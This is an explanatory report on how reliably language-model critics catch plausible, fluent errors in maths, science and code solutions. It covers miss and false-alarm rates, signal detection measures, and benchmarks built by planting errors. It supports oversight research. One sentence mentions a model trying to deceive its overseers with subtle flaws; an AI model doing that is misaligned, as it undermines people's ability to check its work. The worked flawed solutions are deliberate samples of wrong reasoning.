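# How well reasoning-model critics detect plausible, fluent errors

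## What a critic does and the two ways it can fail

In artificial intelligence research, a critic is a language model that people ask to say whether a solution is wrong, and where. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of text. The solution usually comes from another language model, and may be a proof, a piece of code or a diagnosis with its reasons. Papers also call critics verifiers, judges or overseers. A useful critic catches errors that look like good work without rejecting too much work that is good.

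Researchers now mostly use reasoning models as critics. These language models are trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which helps them check solutions as well as produce them. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, asking for the earliest wrong step, if there was one. On competition problems, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o correctly identified that step in 54.4% of the flawed solutions and passed 76.6% of the sound ones. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini managed 83.5% and 95.1%. Both models are now old, but the gap between them shows why the field moved to reasoning models.

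A process reward model does a narrower job. It scores each step of a solution for correctness but does not explain the scores. It is trained on solutions in which every step has a label. The best-known collection, PRM800K, contains 800,000 such labels from human readers.

People turn to critics because checking has become the slow part of the work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematics manuscripts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line, for 42% of the results, which leaves readers to check the rest. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, a rate the three writers consider normal for research mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole exercise.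 They have argued since 1979 that a theorem earns belief only when people read it, attack it and absorb it, and they expect that people won't have enough attention to keep up. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, ran a system built from critics on 11 of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in every one. Companies have a similar problem in everyday work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe firms that have a second model audit the first in code review, content moderation and compliance, because the first produces text much faster than staff can read it.

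Some work is also too hard for the people available to check it. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, who still hesitated over Olympiad problems even though they only had to find errors in existing solutions. The team then gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked because no three annotators agreed on a verdict, even when as many as five reviewed the same solution.

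Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that are too expensive for people to check directly. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of critics for this purpose to William Saunders and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments found that people judging summaries noticed about 50% more flaws when they were also shown model-written critiques. Step-by-step judgments can also be used to train models. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues reported that a system trained on feedback about each step solved 78% of a set of competition problems, well above one trained on final answers alone. When a critic supplies that feedback, its mistakes affect the next model, because training rewards flawed reasoning that the critic accepts and penalizes sound reasoning that it rejects.

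### One problem and four solutions

A car drives out along a road at 60 km/h and returns along it at 40 km/h. What is its average speed for the trip? Average speed is total distance divided by total time. If the road is d km long, the car covers 2d km in d/60 + d/40 = d/24 hours, so its average speed is 48 km/h. This is below the midpoint of the two speeds because the car spends more time at the lower one.

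Suppose a model writes, "The car goes 60 km/h one way and 40 km/h the other, so its average speed is (60 + 40)/2 = 50 km/h." This is a plausible error, a wrong step that fits its surroundings in form and wording, so that only checking its content reveals it. The arithmetic is right, the step uses both numbers from the question, and the answer has the right unit. But the plan is wrong, because the mean of the two speeds would be correct only if the car had driven for equal times at each. Such errors are common. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a detector that looks for signs of error within a model's own solutions to word problems, and in 67.1% of the failed solutions every equation was true. The detector flagged 12% of the solutions that correctly carried out a wrong plan, a lower rate than the 18.3% it flagged among correct solutions.

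The same step can be made to sound more authoritative: "By the standard averaging theorem for symmetric round trips, the mean speed equals the arithmetic mean of the speeds on the two legs, which is exactly 50 km/h." There is no such theorem, and the mathematics is still wrong. If a critic rejects the plain version but accepts this one, the wording changed its verdict.

A solution can also reach the correct answer, 48, through invalid reasoning: "The midpoint of the speeds is 50. The return was 20 km/h slower, and a tenth of 20 is 2, so the average is 50 − 2 = 48 km/h." Nothing justifies subtracting a tenth of the difference. For a car that goes out at 60 and returns at 30, the same method gives 42, while the true average is 40. Real models also make this kind of error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes one that correctly said a mute lowers a violin's resonance frequency,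 but gave as its reason that the mute lowers the amplitude, which is a different quantity. Answer confirmation bias is a critic's tendency to approve reasoning like this because the final answer is correct.

The remaining case is sound but looks odd. "Suppose the road is 120 km long. Then the trip out takes 2 hours and the trip back 3 hours, so the car covers 240 km in 5 hours, which is 48 km/h." The question never mentions 120 km, but the length cancels out, as the calculation with d shows, and 120 is convenient because it is divisible by both 60 and 40. Zheng and colleagues list unwarranted assumptions among the things that make a step wrong, and a critic that applies such a rule superficially will call the 120 km an invented premise. A strict teacher might fault the exposition for not explaining that the length cancels, but the answer is correct.

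The same thing happens with research-level proofs. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, reports a critic that rejected a valid proof because the stated condition on a matrix allows zeros on its diagonal, although specialists in that area assume there are none.

### Misses, false alarms and the place of the error

A critic misses an error if it accepts the 50 km/h solution, and it raises a false alarm if it rejects the 120 km solution. The miss rate is the share of flawed solutions or steps that the critic accepts. The hit rate is the share of flawed ones that it rejects, so a miss rate of 20% is a hit rate of 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct solutions or steps that the critic rejects.

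A false alarm comes with a complaint that someone can check, which takes some time, while a miss gives no sign that anything is wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist's account of doing theory with AI agents, treats each of its critic's findings as a lead that a person must sort, and regards the critic finding nothing as more dangerous. A critic that fails to break a claim has only failed on the attempts it made, and if the critic and the model that wrote the claim both accept the same false lemma, the critic will miss the error.

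Error localization means naming the step where a solution first goes wrong, not just judging the solution wrong. A critic that rejects the 50 km/h solution because the length of the road is missing reaches the right verdict, but its reason doesn't help correct the error. Anyone who acted on it would supply a length and still use the mean of the speeds. Zheng and colleagues therefore credit a critic on a flawed solution only when it names the earliest wrong step. They use the earliest because later steps may follow logically from a wrong number, which makes it unclear whether those steps are correct. This scoring makes o1-mini's 83.5% lower than its hit rate would be, because the remaining 16.5% includes flawed solutions that it rejected at the wrong step.

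However, the first error in a proof is not always the one that invalidates it. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs from undergraduate and doctoral mathematics, and found that small, repairable errors, such as mistakes in notation, often come before the fatal one. The experts recorded the repairable errors and the first fatal error separately.

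The same test measured how often critics reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues counted a rejection only if the critic's explanation agreed with the experts', the share of invalid proofs that critics caught fell by 12.3 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. Recchia and colleagues found something similar on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o distinguished flawed solutions from correct ones about as well as stronger models did but was worse at identifying the flaw.

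Researchers use "false positive" in opposite senses. For Sun, it is a valid proof that the critic rejects, because finding an error counts as a positive result. For Kong and colleagues, it is a flawed proof that the critic accepts, because they count accepting a proof as the positive result. Nie and colleagues also treat valid solutions as the positive class, so their "false-negative rate" is a rate of false alarms. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of process reward models on logic and science, counts a false positive when the checker flags a sound step before the first wrong one, which excludes false alarms on fully correct solutions. To avoid this ambiguity, the rest of this report uses "miss" for an error the critic accepts and "false alarm" for sound work it rejects.

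*LSR-Ben* found that process reward models tend to miss errors, while prompted language models tend to raise false alarms. Individual models can be heavily skewed in either direction. When Zheng and colleagues tested models on competition problems, the small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed 96.8% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 14.8% of the flawed ones. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, passed just 2.7% of the sound solutions.

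### From rates to numbers of solutions

How far a critic's verdicts can be trusted depends on its miss rate, its false-alarm rate and how much of the work is flawed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions contain an error, and the critic has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. It flags 80 of the flawed solutions and 135 of the 900 sound ones, so 37% of its 215 flags are correct. Of the 785 solutions it passes, 20, or about 2.5%, still contain an error.

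If half of the 1,000 solutions were flawed, the same critic would flag 400 flawed and 75 sound ones, and 84% of its flags would be right. Tests often use roughly balanced sets because balance makes both rates easy to measure. A reader who applies the 84% figure to a set where one solution in ten is wrong will trust the flags far too much.

Attempts at open research problems sit at the other extreme, since most of them fail. Let 900 of the 1,000 solutions be flawed. The critic rejects 720 of those and passes 180, and it passes 85 of the 100 sound ones. Experts then have to read 265 solutions to find 85 good ones, about 3.1 for each. Nie and colleagues give the general formula. With p for the share of sound solutions, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the number of solutions that people must read per sound one found is

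1 + (1 − p) × m / (p × (1 − f)).

Halving the miss rate to 10% lowers the 3.1 to 2.1, while halving the false-alarm rate lowers it only to about 2.9, so misses cause most of the work in this setting. False alarms cause a different problem, because the 15 sound solutions the critic rejected may include the discovery everyone was looking for, and nobody will read them again. Nie and colleagues therefore set a low limit on false alarms, such as 5%, and look for the critic with the fewest misses within it.

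### A better critic or a stricter one

Any critic can reach a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything. To compare two critics fairly, one has to separate how well they tell flawed work from sound work from how readily they reject. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in 1966 for experiments on human perception, provides a way to do it. The theory supposes that each solution yields some amount of evidence of error, and that the critic rejects when the amount passes a threshold. For sound solutions the amounts scatter in a bell curve around one average, and for flawed solutions in a bell curve of the same width around a higher one. The distance between the two averages, in units of that width, is called d' ("d prime"). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard estimate:

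d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A critic that guesses at random has a d' of 0.

The critic from the calculation above catches 80% of errors with 15% false alarms, so its d' is 0.842 − (−1.036) = 1.88. A stricter critic that catches 95% with 40% false alarms has a d' of 1.645 − (−0.253) = 1.90. The two critics tell flawed from sound about equally well but use different thresholds. The criterion c measures the threshold and equals minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. It is 0.10 for the first critic and −0.70 for the stricter one, and a lower value means the critic rejects more readily.

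In the pile where 100 of the 1,000 solutions are flawed, the stricter critic flags 95 flawed and 360 sound ones, so only 21% of its flags are right. It misses 15 fewer flawed solutions than the milder critic but raises 225 more false alarms. The stricter critic is the better choice if a miss does more than fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm, which may well be true for a bridge design but is unlikely for homework.

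Chen and colleagues had five language models audit restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommended restaurant either met all of the customer's requirements or broke exactly one. The researchers varied how detailed an account of careful checking came with the recommendation. Going from no account to a detailed one raised false alarms from 39% to 60% and cut accuracy from 80% to 70%, while d', which measures how well the models told good recommendations from bad, stayed roughly level at 2.42 and 2.66. This suggests that accuracy fell because the models became readier to reject recommendations, not because they became worse at telling them apart. However, the models could always see the review that exposed a bad choice, and they caught 99% to 100% of the errors. At rates that high, d' depends heavily on a statistical correction, so its small rise means little.

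Kong and colleagues' main score for plain verdicts is the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected. GPT-5.5 scored 76.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.4. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs and 21.1% of the valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% and 3.6%. Those rates give similar d' values, 1.42 for GPT-5.5 and 1.49 for Claude Opus 4.8, so the wide gap in scores comes almost entirely from strictness. Neither model did well, partly because the team had dropped the easy cases and kept the proofs on which a checking model wavered from one run to the next.

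The assumption that both bell curves have the same width may fail for critics. Flawed solutions are a mixed lot, from glaring slips to errors that leave no visible trace, and their evidence could easily scatter more widely than that of sound ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives the adjusted measure for this case, with s for the width of the sound curve divided by the width of the flawed one:

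d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (s × z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)).

When s is 1, this equals d'. When s is 0.8, the critic that catches 80% scores 1.89 and the one that catches 95% scores 1.73, so they no longer tie and the milder critic scores higher. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to determine s. To estimate it, researchers need graded confidence ratings, which let them plot hits against false alarms at many thresholds. They can also use the area under that curve to compare critics without assuming bell curves.

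## How errors are planted in sound solutions

To measure how often a critic misses errors, a researcher needs flawed solutions and must know where each one goes wrong. Searching existing solutions for errors is slow, and experts often disagree about what they find. It is quicker to insert an error into a correct solution. Whoever inserts the error knows where it is and what kind it is, and can keep the original for comparison. But the altered solution is labeled wrong because someone tried to make it wrong, and that attempt can fail in several ways.

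### Building one item

Take the car problem again. Written out, the sound solution has four steps:

1. Let the road be d km long.
2. The trip out takes d/60 hours and the trip back takes d/40 hours.
3. The whole trip takes d/60 + d/40 = d/24 hours.
4. The car covers 2d km, so its average speed is 2d ÷ (d/24) = 48 km/h.

The starting solution must be sound, and some published ones are not. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced reasoning errors in GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, into later tests whose makers had assumed the original labels were correct. A critic that finds one of these errors is marked wrong because the answer key lists a different step. Recchia and colleagues began with 187 problems in mathematics, science, engineering and finance that had expert-written solutions, and kept 95, partly because some of the originals contained mistakes.

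Suppose the planter now changes step 3 to "d/60 + d/40 = d/25 hours" and plants no other error. With only one flaw per solution, researchers can tell which kind of error a critic missed. The flaw should also matter to the conclusion. In *FLAWS* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planted more than 13,000 errors in 623 scientific papers, each aimed at one of the paper's main claims. Earlier tests used fixed lists of error types, which can produce errors that don't affect a paper's argument.

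The planter must then decide what to do with step 4. If it still divides by d/24, it contradicts step 3, and a critic can notice the mismatch without adding the fractions. If the planter carries the error through, step 4 becomes 2d ÷ (d/25) = 50 km/h, and the test is harder because a critic has to redo the addition or solve the problem afresh. Zheng and colleagues credit only the earliest wrong step, which avoids having to label the new step 4. *CECOR* (2026) produces false factual claims by altering one component at a time and then rewriting the whole as a fluent claim, so that inconsistencies don't spread. An error carried through can also cancel out. In four of the 95 solutions that Recchia and colleagues corrupted, the final answer was still right.

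A change planted as an error sometimes leaves the solution sound. If the planter tries to insert an unwarranted assumption by writing "Let the road be 120 km long", the solution still holds, because the length cancels. The answer key will still list it as flawed, so a critic that rightly accepts it will be scored as missing an error. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a model planted errors in scientific papers, which then went through validation and verification. The researchers read 40 of the errors that survived and judged 33 genuine, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. A perfect critic would appear to miss between 5% and 17.5% of those 40, depending on how it judged the ambiguous ones.

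A planted error is easiest to confirm when a computer can check it. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 put subtle bugs into working Python programs and kept only the programs that then failed a test case. In *FormalRx* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 planted errors in formal statements, which are mathematical claims in a language that a computer can process, so that they no longer matched the same claims in ordinary words. The researchers discarded about 14,000 of the 70,000 candidates because they did not compile. A second model checked the labels of the rest, and 52,521 items survived. A compiler can't check whether a formal statement still means the same as the original sentence, so for that the researchers relied on the second model's judgement.

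The edited step may also stand out in style, because a model that rewrites one step of someone else's solution may use longer sentences or different notation. A critic could then flag the step without checking it. One item in *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of planted errors, even refers to the error in its last step: "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x." Style can also lead a critic to miss an error. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, one test of models that score answers pairs a truncated correct answer with a detailed flawed one, so a bias against short answers can outweigh the flaw.

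One remedy is to put sound and flawed solutions through the same process. For their graduate-level science questions, Recchia and colleagues had the same version of GPT-4 draft both the sound step-by-step solution and the flawed one. They did not do this in their Python test, where people wrote the sound programs and GPT-4 edited all the buggy ones. Another control is to have the model rewrite some sound solutions without planting errors. If critics reject those more often than the originals, they are reacting to the rewriting.

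### Mechanical edits

The simplest way to plant a flaw is to change one operator or number, or to delete, repeat or swap whole steps. Nearly all the wording still comes from the sound solution, so the style stays consistent. In the car solution, deleting step 3 means that step 4 divides by d/24, which the solution never derives. Swapping steps 3 and 4 puts the speed before the total time it depends on. Every remaining sentence is still true after either edit, so a critic that checks sentences one at a time will find nothing.

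*MAMath-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 203 mathematics solutions with planted errors: 83 have a wrong calculation, and 30 each have a redundant, missing, repeated or swapped step. Eight graduate students, working in pairs, reviewed the edits blind, and two professors settled disagreements. The team published its results in October 2026 after testing single models, the newest being GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and multi-agent systems built on GPT-4.1.

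Several systems found repeated steps and wrong calculations almost every time. No system found more than about 33% of the redundant steps, and many found around 10%. Even the strongest had only moderate success with missing steps. Most scored close to zero on swapped steps, where Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, did best. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are much better at noticing errors visible in a single place than errors in how steps depend on one another.

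The prompts named the kind of flaw to look for and asked for step numbers, so no system had to decide whether a solution was flawed, and the test could not measure false alarms. With 30 items in a class, a single item moves the rate by 3.3 points. The wrong calculations were probably easier to find than they could have been, because the annotators left the surrounding steps unchanged, which tends to leave a contradiction. The results for missing and swapped steps are more worrying than those for redundant steps, which make a solution clumsy but not wrong. A model that is told two steps were swapped and still can't identify them is probably not tracking which step relies on which, though some of the failures may come from having to give the exact pair of numbers.

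### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can give a reason for a false step and carry its consequences forward, which a mechanical edit can't do. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test for models that judge formal proofs, used Claude Opus 4.5 to plant errors instead of fixed rules, because telling a meaningful change from a trivial syntax error takes some understanding of the proof. The researchers had Claude sort the mistakes that theorem-proving models commonly make, such as applying a lemma to the wrong objects, and then plant mistakes of the same kinds. For other items, they added comments that defended the flawed reasoning.

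PRMBench applies this approach to 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Song and colleagues took fully correct solutions from PRM800K, a set of human step labels, and had GPT-4o rewrite them, using a separate prompt for each kind of flaw. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. Each of the eight kinds of flaw has about 750 items, and a ninth group of 165 items contains only correct alternative solutions, to test for false alarms.

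In the "deception" class, GPT-4o altered a true statement slightly so that it still looked true. For the car, such a step might be "The car covers equal distances at the two speeds, so its average speed is their mean." That rule holds for equal times, not equal distances. This class comes closest to the plausible errors that matter most for critics. But the classes overlap. The same sentence applies a rule that holds in other cases, which fits PRMBench's definition of "domain inconsistency", so an item's class depends on which prompt GPT-4o received.

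Critics and process reward models judge every step. Song and colleagues then compute an F1 score for identifying correct steps and another for identifying wrong ones, and publish the average. For each group, the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of steps the model put in the group that belong there, and recall, the share of the group's steps that the model identified. Because most steps are correct, a model that accepts everything scores about 45. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accepted 99% of the wrong steps in the deceptive items and still scored 46.8.

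The table gives the averages for four commercial models: GPT-4o, o1-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with and without extended reasoning. The human scores come from three volunteers with bachelor's degrees who judged 50 items from each class.

| Planted flaw | Wrong steps caught | Sound steps rejected | Models' score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 50.2% | 15.1% | 64.6 | 80.2 |
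| Circular reasoning | 46.1% | 20.8% | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| Statement contrary to fact | 62.5% | 14.0% | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction between steps | 73.6% | 16.7% | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Rule from the wrong domain | 80.7% | 18.8% | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| False statement made with confidence | 63.5% | 12.1% | 70.7 | 86.1 |
| Missing condition | 35.4% | 12.9% | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| Deception | 45.0% | 12.6% | 65.6 | 82.1 |

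The models caught four fifths of the wrong steps when a rule came from the wrong domain, but fewer than half in the deceptive items and about a third in items with a missing condition. Strictness doesn't explain the gap between misplaced rules and deception. Calculated from the published rates, d' for all four models is between 1.7 and 1.9 for misplaced rules and about 1.0 for deception, so they were worse at telling deceptive steps from sound ones. Detection was again weakest where something was missing from the text, as with the missing steps in MAMath-Bench.

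Extended reasoning did not help Gemini with deception. Without it, Gemini caught 55.5% of the wrong steps and rejected 17.3% of the sound ones. With it, Gemini caught 37.0% and rejected 8.2%. Both pairs give a d' of almost 1.1, so reasoning mainly made Gemini more likely to accept steps. DeepSeek-R1 did somewhat better, catching 54.1% with 12.7% false alarms, a d' of 1.24, although Song and colleagues tested it and o1-mini on only 394 items across all classes. The best model on deception was a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which caught 44.3% and rejected 6.1% of the sound steps, a d' of 1.40. All 25 models in the study date from early 2025 or before. Reasoning models have improved greatly since then, so the order of the classes may have changed less than the percentages.

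Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items. More than 92% passed as solutions that someone might plausibly write and that were wrong in the intended way. The labels on individual steps are less certain. In one published example the solver needs a product of sines, and GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for a sum:

sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2).

The step that states this formula is labeled "wrong", although the formula is true but useless there. Gemini with extended reasoning accepted the step, which counted as a miss. The same item ends with the remark about "the mistake" quoted earlier, which is labeled "correct". GPT-4o rejected that remark, and this was its only disagreement with the answer key on the item.

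A high PRMBench score is also a poor guide to how well a model picks correct answers. Song and colleagues had 13 process reward models choose the best of eight attempts at each problem in four question sets. The models' PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 68.2, but the attempts they chose were correct 82.6% to 84.4% of the time. A process reward model can evidently pick correct answers without detecting where the reasoning fails.

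### Revision by experts

Experts know which mistakes sound right in their field and can judge how serious each one is. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built 48 proofs by hand from six problems of the 2025 US mathematical olympiad. They drew a target grade at random, then damaged a sound proof until it deserved that grade under the marking scheme. To make more items, they gave a language model one human-made example and had it plant errors, then critique and revise the result until the proof passed its critique several times in a row.

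Experts graded 50 of the model's proofs on a scale from 0 to 7, and in 83% of cases their grade was within one point of the intended one. Two experts grading the same proof never differed by more than one point, so their disagreements can't explain the remaining 17%, which were clearly better or worse than intended. These mismatches matter less for a critic that only accepts or rejects proofs than for one that gives partial credit, but a reasonable reader may let a flaw pass if it is much milder than intended.

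Recchia and colleagues wrote deliberately deceptive arguments for wrong answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are hard to answer by searching the web. GPT-4 drafted an argument for each question, and 20 specialists, 17 of whom had doctorates, revised the drafts. The instructions asked for errors subtle enough to convince a non-expert who had time to search the internet and use a calculator. The first error also had to be clear enough for other experts to identify the same step. The specialists rewrote or modified 165 drafts and accepted 33 unchanged, using their own judgment of what would fool a non-expert. In 19 cases the team changed the answer options, mostly because the specialists couldn't build a convincing case for a wrong option as written.

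This is one of five sets in FindTheFlaws, and the others get their flaws differently. For CELS, which covers law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, models argued for opposite answers to the same question, and experts marked each sentence. The table gives the number of usable items and the best result for any model in the 2026 version of the study. That version added OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all from spring 2025. The F1 score, from 0 to 1, measures how well a model identifies the sound items. The last column gives the share of flawed items in which the model described the same error as the experts, as judged by a Claude model.

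| Set | Subject | Source of the flaws | Usable items | Best F1 | Error named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate science | GPT-4 drafts that experts revised | 382 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science, engineering, finance | GPT-4 edits that researchers reviewed | 190 | 0.87 | 87% |
| Python650 | Programming | GPT-4 bugs that test cases exposed | 633 programs | 0.98 | not tested |
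| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | GPT-4's own answers | 222 | 0.94 | 80% |
| CELS Law | US contract and evidence law | Models' arguments | 40 (522 sentences) | 0.90 | 82% |
| CELS Lojban | Lojban grammar | Models' arguments | 120 (1,218 sentences) | 0.90 | 87% |
| CELS Surgery | Surgery | Models' arguments | 212 (2,282 sentences) | 0.94 | 82% |

Models had the most trouble with the flaws that experts had revised, and they also improved more slowly on them. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best model named the planted error in 65.4% of the expert-revised science solutions. The best rate in the later version was 69.1%, a gain within the margin of error. For the TheoremQA solutions, where researchers mostly corrected GPT-4's edits, the best rate rose from 74.7% to 87.4%. Expert revision may produce flaws that stay difficult for longer, but the science questions are also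 harder, so this comparison can't separate the two causes. Some of the shortfall comes from ambiguity about which error is the first. Even when o3 saw the sound and flawed science solutions together, it agreed with the experts about the first error in only 78.5% of cases.

The March 2025 results also include false alarms, which were very common on the science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 95.8% of the flawed solutions and 62.3% of the sound ones. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini rejected the same share of flawed solutions but 44.5% of the sound ones. GPT-4o rejected 74.9% and 34.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini had equal catch rates, but o3-mini was clearly the best of the three on d', which also accounts for false alarms. It scored 1.87, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.41 and GPT-4o at 1.08.

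On the Python programs, o3-mini caught 97.8% of the bugs and rejected only 3.5% of the sound programs. Recchia and colleagues had chosen the buggy programs because an early GPT-4 missed the bugs, but this did little to make the test hard for o3-mini. Explanations of the programs were harder to judge than the programs themselves. When an explanation reached the right verdict for bad reasons, the best model identified the flaw in 40% of cases and expert programmers did so in 26%.

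Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws are somewhat artificial and may differ from those of a model trying to deceive its overseers. Planted flaws may also differ from a model's unintentional mistakes, which is why *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested planted errors and a model's own errors separately.

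## Planted errors compared with natural errors

Planted errors can be easier or harder for critics to catch than natural errors, the ones that models and people make while trying to solve a problem. The difference depends on how the errors were planted. Critics catch a swapped operator in a short program more often than a bug that a model wrote by accident. But a bug that a programmer hides and then tests against a critic can be harder to catch than a natural one, and so can a citation that a language model invents on request. Comparisons are difficult because planted and natural errors usually also differ in the difficulty of the problem, the kind of mistake, the model that wrote them and the reliability of the answer key.

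### The same designs with both kinds of bug

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests critics on correct and buggy solutions to the same problems. It has 114 designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each design has a written specification and two modules that compile and have the same inputs and outputs, but only one passes a simulation test. A critic sees the specification and one of the modules, cannot run the code, and must answer "correct" or "buggy", or abstain, with a short reason. Because every buggy module has a correct counterpart, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate come from the same designs.

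In 97 of the pairs, the bug is natural and comes from a failed attempt by one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models to write the module. In the other 17, engineers planted the bug by hand. In November 2026, Mahmud gave all 228 modules to 12 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, including the recent Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and the much older GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

For 42 of the designs with a natural bug, there was also a version with a planted one, made by mechanically changing one thing in the correct module, such as swapping an operator, reversing a comparison or shifting a number by one. Twelve critics judged all 42 designs, giving 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. They missed 28 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 planted ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct modules 22.0% of the time in the natural half and 20.6% in the planted half. The pooled rates give a d' of about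 2.4 for natural bugs and 2.9 for planted ones, so the critics were better at telling planted bugs from correct code, not just stricter with them.

Ten of the 12 critics missed more natural bugs than planted ones. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one planted bug and no natural ones. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest critic, accounts for 9 of the 28 misses on natural bugs and 4 of the 9 on planted bugs, but the other critics show the same pattern, with 19 natural misses and 5 planted ones.

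The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Pooling all 504 verdicts gives a statistically significant difference, but they concern only 42 bugs, and critics often fail on the same items. In the full test, at least half of the models failed on 22 of the 114 pairs. No single model's difference in accuracy was significant after Mahmud corrected for 12 comparisons. The model o4-mini rejected 6 of the 42 correct modules in one half and 3 in the other, although the modules were identical. The same kind of variation could easily produce a gap of two or three misses for any one model.

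Mahmud suggests that a mechanical change alters one visible symbol, while a model's bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. One natural bug made a circuit reset as soon as the reset signal arrived, although the specification required every change to wait for the clock. The reset code was otherwise ordinary, and this was the only bug that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed in the full test. Memory may also help models find mechanically planted bugs, because the correct modules come from a public collection that may be in their training data. A model could then notice one changed symbol in a familiar text without working out what the circuit does.

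### False alarms, reasons and faulty labels

Over all 114 pairs, the 12 critics together missed the bug in 59 of 1,368 verdicts (4.3%) and raised a false alarm in 325 of 1,368 (23.8%). Llama 3.3 70B made 30 of the misses. Each of the other 11 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 missed two bugs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four, but Haiku was better at telling buggy code from correct code, with a d' of about 3.9 compared with 1.9 for GPT-4.1. The two models therefore differ in more than strictness. Mahmud read the false alarms and found that many came from misapplied Verilog rules or from requirements that the specification never stated. In other cases, a critic objected to a legal construct from a newer version of the language. The main test also asked for the verdict before the reason, which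 led the weaker models to reject more correct code.

Mahmud also checked the critics' explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each explanation described the real defect, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements. A person then read the 50 explanations that the judges had marked as false claims and confirmed 48 of them. The critics had identified the real defect in 94% of the rejections. If only those count as catches, the miss rate rises from 4.3% to 9.8%.

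Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 named the real defect every time they rejected a buggy module. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules and gave the right reason for 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module with the premature reset, but blamed a legal construct elsewhere in the code and never mentioned the reset. Both judges rated explanations from their own company's models more favorably, by up to 9 points in the case of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The check did not cover the mechanically planted bugs, so it can't show whether critics explain those any better.

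Faulty labels had an even larger effect on the miss rate. After running the original test of 120 designs, Mahmud found six whose "buggy" modules had no fault in their logic and failed only because of how the simulator works. Three of them included a short delay that put their output out of step with the simulator's clock. All 12 critics accepted one of the six modules, which was the right verdict. The six designs had produced 59 supposed misses, as many as the other 114 designs together, and removing them lowered the pooled miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. That difference is as large as the gap between natural and planted bugs on the 42 matched designs. The three modules with delays also accounted for all the apparent misses on one generator's bugs, which most critics had seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the time.

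At least one faulty label still inflates the count of false alarms. A module labeled correct contradicts the table of values in its own specification, and all 12 critics rejected it, which accounts for 12 of the 325 false alarms.

### Planted errors that are harder than natural ones

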